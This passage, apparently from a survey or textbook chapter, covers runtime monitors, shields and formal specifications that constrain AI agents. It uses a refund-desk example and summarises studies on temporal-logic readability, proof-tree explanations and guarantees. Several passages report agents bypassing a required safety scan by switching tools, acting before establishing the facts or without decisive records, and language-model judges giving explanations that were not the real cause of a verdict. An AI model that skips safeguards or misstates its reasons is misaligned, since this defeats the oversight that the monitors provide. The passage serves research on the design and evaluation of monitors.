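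The proof shows that the corrected call follows the policy, but not that the customer wants it. A customer who asks for a refund to card 5520 may have closed the account behind card 4401. The host should therefore pass the corrected call to the agent as a suggestion, and the agent should ask the customer before proceeding.

People can judge such cases, but their time is limited. *Sapien* returns denials to the agent, because sending each one to the user would shift the work of enforcement to them. It suggests a separate confirmation step for permitted actions that are hard to undo, such as a large transfer. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to one exact action, as Redpanda's proxy does with approvals. A LEANGUARD confirmation also works only once and lapses if the relevant data changes before the agent uses it.

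A rule that requires approval also needs someone to give it. Sankar and colleagues ran a second test, on a benchmark of attacks against agents, with a set-up that allowed reading but provided no approvals for changes. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on harmless telecom tasks, which rarely need changes, stayed at 75%.

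Soteria handles replanning by preparing alternatives in advance. The model writes a plan with steps and branches, and a program checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path follows the rules. If a check fails, the model gets a diagnosis and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the best one it has and relies on the monitor. The agent may depart from the plan during the run. If the monitor then blocks a call, the agent can look up which steps remain. In a conversation, Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message, which explains much of the extra cost on airline and retail tasks.

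When an agent replans, it can also drop a safeguard along with the failed step. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied tasks with a required precaution, such as scanning a file before uploading it. If the scanner fails, an agent may upload the file another way without scanning it. Their system, ARGUS, attaches the requirement to the upload itself, so it applies whichever tool the agent uses. ARGUS checks the requirement again just before the upload.

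Ma and colleagues compared unprotected agents with agents under two forms of enforcement, across 864 runs. The unprotected agents skipped a precaution 97 times, and the agents under enforcement never did. One form of enforcement only blocked calls, while the other also gave the agent trusted guidance on how to recover. When a service had failed, the guidance raised DeepSeek Flash's rate of completing tasks with all precautions taken by 22 percentage points, but the benefit varied between models. Ma and colleagues count stopping as correct if no safe route remains.

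### Acting before the facts are established

How often a monitor has to intervene depends on whether agents check the facts before they act. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested whether agents do this with SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases from areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. They tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other recent models, each with two agent programs. In one example, before an agent refunds a duplicate charge, C2, it has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, that the shop can refund it, and that the amount is right. Looking up another charge, C1, doesn't count, even if the amounts are the same.

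In cases that called for a single action, the agents often acted before establishing all the facts. This happened in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which the agent attempted an action, depending on the model and program. When the agent established the facts first, its action was correct at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and program, and 83% of the time in the other.

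These tests included no monitor, but they suggest that a rule requiring particular lookups would block many first attempts, and that a refusal naming the missing lookup would often be enough to get the agent to act correctly. The benefit of such a refusal is less certain, because the agents may have established the facts mainly in the easier cases.

The agents could usually tell whether an action was justified when they were given the facts. Eight of the ten combinations judged more than 90% of these cases correctly. Asking an agent whether an action is justified is therefore a poor test of whether it will investigate before acting.

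A monitor can't correct the opposite mistake, when an agent stops too soon. When the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing, agents stopped before finishing the investigation 21.7% to 62.9% of the time. They proposed no forbidden call, so a monitor would have had nothing to block. *Sapien* describes the same limit in its own system, which prevents unauthorised calls but doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its work.

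Lin and colleagues also made a decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases and reran three of the agents. The agents still acted in about half of the runs. A monitor that required the record would have blocked all of these actions, and retrying could not have supplied the missing record. The agent's only correct course would have been to explain the problem and stop, but a benchmark that counts only completed actions would score that as a failure.

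## What people can learn from rules, verdicts and proofs

Suppose the refund desk's monitor blocks a payment and an employee has to deal with the complaint. The employee may wonder what the rule requires, why this payment broke it, how far to trust the monitor, and why the agent proposed the payment at all. People who call monitors and shields "interpretable" could be making any of four claims:

- A person can read the rule and tell which runs it allows.
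- A person can see why the device gave a particular verdict.
- A person can tell what a proof about the device establishes.
- A person can understand why the agent chose its action.

People can inspect rules, verdicts and proofs, so the devices can at least support the first three claims, but they provide almost no information about the agent's reasons.

### The agent's reasons

A monitor's verdict depends only on the specification and the trace, so two agents that produce the same trace get the same verdict, however differently they chose their actions. Suppose two agents both look up order 1182 and refund card 4401. One chose the card because the order's record names it, and the other because it is the first card on the customer's profile. The monitor correctly permits both refunds. The agents act differently only when a customer has paid with the second card on the profile, in which case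 the agent that picks the first card refunds the wrong one. Nobody could have predicted this error from the earlier verdicts.

A shield's model describes the environment but not how the agent chooses. If the shield permits only one action, that fully explains why the agent took it. Otherwise, the shield explains only why some alternatives were unavailable. ProbGuard's Markov chain describes the agent, but only how often it moved from one state to another. To learn why it did so, researchers would have to study the network's internal computation, which none of these devices examine.

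### Reading and writing temporal logic

The research in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the subject noticed it.

They first had 90 students write and answer questions, to find out which formulas people misunderstand. They then tested three more groups on short formulas about coloured lights or a locomotive. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether given traces satisfied a formula. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later tested further groups:

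| Participants | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | |
| 57 students of applied logic | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew temporal logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students of applied logic, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| *Later study* | | |
| 40 students on a course that relies on temporal logic | 16% | 21% to 25% |
| 24 people reached through a research symposium on temporal logic | 20% | 34% |
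| 31 students of embedded systems, before any lecture on it | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students of embedded systems, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

The questions varied, so small differences between groups mean little. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and even specialists got many wrong.

Three of the common mistakes would matter at the refund desk. One is the belief that "x until y" allows y never to happen, which was held by half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud. They would expect `(not read_order) until authenticated` to accept the conversation about opening hours, but the formula rejects it because authentication never happens.

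The most frequent writing mistake in the first study was to leave out "always". Without it, the authentication rule becomes:

`read_order → once authenticated`

This formula constrains only the first event. Because the refund desk's conversations start with a message, all of them would pass.

The third mistake concerns "exactly once". In the later study, 14 people, some of them from the symposium group, wrote a formula of this kind:

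`eventually (refund and next always not refund)`

The rule requires a last refund but doesn't rule out earlier ones, so a run in which the agent refunds order 1182 twice would satisfy it.

*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutoring program built around such misconceptions. The shop's rules may be easier to read than these formulas, because most of the shop's rules look back with "once" and the studies tested only operators that look forward. That is a guess, and the shop would do better to test its reviewers than to rely on it.

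### Judging everything a rule allows

A reviewer has to check a formula against what the user intends, as well as put it into English. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula sound if the user intends everything it allows, and complete if it allows everything the user intends. No program can check either property by itself, because only the user knows what they intend. The shop's original authentication rule, which let the agent read C18's order after C17 had authenticated, was complete but unsound.

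In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people notice unsound rules. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a team playing capture-the-flag on a grid. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time intervals to the usual operators. For each one, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, at least one such plan loses, or no plan can meet it.

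Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "every plan wins" would have scored about 50%. They leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, the ones a safety reviewer most needs to catch.

Siu and colleagues presented each specification as a formula, indented English or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed temporal logic makes systems interpretable, and found that none had tested this on people other than its authors.

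*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study with 55 people, tested whether working through examples helps. Participants answered a simpler yes-or-no question about whether every route permitted by the specification wins. One group only answered the question. The other two groups first had to draw routes that met the specification, either one losing route to show that the specification was invalid or three winning routes to support calling it valid. For one of these two groups, a runtime monitor checked that each route met the specification.

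| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answered only | 62% |
| Drew routes | 66% |
| Drew routes and received feedback | 67% |

All three groups did better than chance (50%), but the differences between them were not significant. Three winning routes don't show that every route wins, and participants had to think of a losing route themselves.

People do better at narrower tasks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants without training in logic used a guided interface to build and interpret temporal queries about an agent's behaviour. They did well overall, although some struggled with parts of the notation. They only had to understand what a query describes, which is a narrower task than searching everything a rule allows for an unacceptable case.

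Ratings are weaker evidence than either kind of test. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained participants rated machine-written specifications for ordinary programs about as helpful as the reference specifications. These ratings are not enough to show that the specifications help, because in the experiment by Siu and colleagues, the format participants liked best did not make them more accurate.

The most promising aid is a program that supplies the examples. The later study by Greenman and colleagues suggests showing traces that satisfy only part of a condition. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates examples for a formula. Its users found gaps between what they had written and what they meant, but those users were the paper's authors. At the refund desk, such a tool might display the run in which C17 authenticates and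 the agent reads C18's order, and ask whether to allow it.

A reviewer who notices a problem can then describe it in plain language. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) reports that such feedback substantially improved language models' translations into signal temporal logic. The improvement depended on the quality of the feedback, and a reviewer who overlooks the C18 run cannot give feedback on it.

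### A proof tree for a blocked payment

If a monitor reports only "violated", the employee has to search the log for the reason. A monitor can also return a witness, which is the set of events that make the verdict correct. In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, Lima, Herasimau and colleagues built a monitor that returns a complete proof tree. Each step follows from the definition of an operator. For example, "F → G" is false at an event if F is true there and G is false, and "once F" is false if F is false at that event and every earlier one.

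That monitor handles time limits but not data. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel) extends the method to formulas with variables, which are needed to express the payee rule.

Suppose that at event 5 in the refund desk's trace, the employee approved account 9025 by mistake. The $6 payment to account 9052 at event 6 then breaks the payee rule, and the core of the proof tree looks like this:

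```
At 6, FALSE: pay(9052) and new(9052) → once approved(9052)
 ├─ At 6, TRUE: pay(9052) and new(9052)
 │   ├─ At 6, TRUE: pay(9052)
 │   └─ At 6, TRUE: new(9052)
 └─ At 6, FALSE: once approved(9052)
     └─ At 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, FALSE: approved(9052)
```

The employee can check the tree's lowest lines against the log and the shop's records. Account 9025 doesn't appear in the tree, because that approval is irrelevant to the violation. But an employee who looks for the missing approval will find event 5 and notice the swapped digits.

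A single event is enough to explain why a condition with "once" is true, but explaining why it is false takes the whole history. Other operators allow shorter explanations. Suppose reading an order requires `(not logged_out) since authenticated`. A customer authenticates at event 2 and logs out at event 7, and the agent reads an order at event 9. The log-out and the lack of a new authentication at events 7 to 9 are enough to prove the violation, so the tree can leave out everything before event 7. When several trees are valid, the monitor by Lima, Herasimau and colleagues is designed to return one of the smallest.

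Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel handle a rule about "every account" without needing infinitely many branches. They use one branch for all the accounts that appear in neither the log nor the formula, since those accounts all behave alike. This works because their language can't test whether two variables are equal.

Explanations are useful for satisfied rules too. If a rule forbids `refunds` because someone misspelled `refund`, the proof trees would show that no `refunds` event occurred, even on a day with fifty refunds.

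If a classifier supplies a predicate such as `reported_stolen(4401)`, the tree ends at that label and doesn't show why the classifier assigned it. The trees may also be harder to read than they look. In *WHYMON*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel present the version with variables as a tool with an interactive display. The evidence for its readability consists of worked examples, so it needs the kind of test that Siu and colleagues gave to formulas.

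A shield needs a different kind of witness, because it blocks actions that haven't broken any rule yet. If the agent tries to close the water tank's valve at 3 litres, the witness is a possible sequence of events in which users draw 1 litre each second and the tank runs dry before the valve is allowed to open again. The program that computes the shield can produce these witnesses if it records the round in which it removed each state. From any removed state, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that either causes a violation immediately or leads to a state removed in an earlier round, so following these responses leads to a violation after finitely many steps.

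### Explanations written by a language model

A language-model judge can explain its verdicts, but the explanation is more model output and may not reflect what caused the verdict. Suppose a judge blocks the refund to card 4401 and writes that the customer never authenticated. The employee can check event 2 and reject this explanation. A harder case is a judge that writes "the customer's story is inconsistent" when it actually blocked the refund because of the customer's rude tone. The story may be inconsistent, so the explanation can be true without being the reason for the verdict.

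Testers can check whether tone affected the verdict by rewriting the message politely, leaving the story unchanged, and running the judge again. If the judge now permits the refund, tone mattered. They would need many such pairs of messages to learn how the judge behaves in general.

A proof tree doesn't need this kind of test because it shows that the verdict is correct according to the specification, even if the monitor's program reached it by different steps. A language model could still turn the tree into a friendlier message for the customer, as long as the employee can see the original.

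### How to read a guarantee

A proof tree justifies one verdict, while a guarantee covers every run of a certain kind. To understand a guarantee, a reader has to find the theorem, its assumptions, and the components that people trust without proof.

Lima and colleagues give a good example. They proved that a tree for a verdict exists exactly when the verdict is correct. This doesn't show that their monitors find the right tree, and the programs that search for trees have no correctness proof. Instead, *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* provides a separate program that checks finished trees, with a proof of its correctness in the proof assistant Isabelle. A bug in the monitor can produce a bad tree, but the checker will reject it. The table compares this guarantee with the one for the shop's refund limit, `R + x ≤ P`:

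| | Checked verdict | Refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | If the checker accepts a tree, the verdict is correct for this formula and this log. | Refunds for an order never add up to more than its price. |
| Assumptions | The log records what happened. | Every refund passes through the monitor, one at a time. |
| Trusted without proof | Isabelle, the translation of the checker into a running program, and the code that reads the log | the code that looks up prices and adds up refunds |
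| Not covered | whether the formula is the rule the shop meant | money that the agent sends with `pay` |

Readers should also check whether the proofs and the tests cover the same component. Lima, Herasimau and colleagues proved properties of their checker and used it to test the faster monitor, but those tests don't prove the monitor correct. Tether's proofs are similarly limited because they begin only after it has translated system calls into abstract actions.

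A correct proof can also establish very little if a trivial program could satisfy the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) collects formal specifications for which AI systems must write programs and prove them correct. It reports that a random sample of its translated specifications contained a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some of these had lost content in translation, and others had been incomplete from the start.

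One way to find what a theorem leaves out is to imagine the least useful agent that would satisfy it. An agent that only greets customers would satisfy the shop's three original rules, so a manager shouldn't read the guarantee as a promise of good service.

### Large rule sets and large shields

In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people misjudged specifications of only 17 to 49 symbols, and length made no significant difference within that range. Real rule sets are much longer, and their rules interact. The specification for Tether's experiments had 24 rules, which form 276 pairs. A person who understands each rule separately may not have considered how any two of them interact. The two network rules at the refund desk, for example, each looked harmless alone, but one opened a way around the other.

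Reading the rules more carefully won't solve this, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of rules. A solver can check the whole set with a single query, like the one about the order database. The reader then has to understand the question, the answer and the assumptions, but not every rule. But the answer covers only what somebody thought to ask.

For a large shield, a program can group states that have the same permitted actions. The water tank's game has 602 states, and nobody would want to read them as a list. But with levels in whole litres, the shield's decisions fit into a small table:

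| Valve | May stay as it is | May switch |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for at least three seconds | at 2 litres or more | at 93 litres or less |
| Open for at least three seconds | at 97 litres or less | at 4 litres or more |
| Switched less than three seconds ago | always | never |

This summary is exact for every state that the shielded tank can reach.

The table is short because each decision changes only once as the water rises. A drone's shield may depend on its position, the wind and another drone's position, and the permitted moves may form no simple pattern. Programs can then use decision diagrams, which branch on one variable at a time and store identical branches only once. Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel use a related structure to combine explanations for many accounts or customers. These structures save memory and remove repetition, but people may still be unable to read the result.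 Decision trees gave no significant advantage in the experiment by Siu and colleagues, even for short specifications.

If no exact summary is short enough, an approximate one can still help, provided the reader knows in which direction it errs. A summary used to rule out harmful actions must include every action the shield permits, though it may also include some that it blocks. The real limit is 93 litres, so "The valve may open at 95 litres or less" is safe for this purpose. An engineer checking whether the tank can always reach a useful level needs a summary that includes only actions the shield permits, such as "The valve may open at 90 litres or less". That summary would be wrong for a safety review because it omits the openings permitted between 90 and 93 litres.
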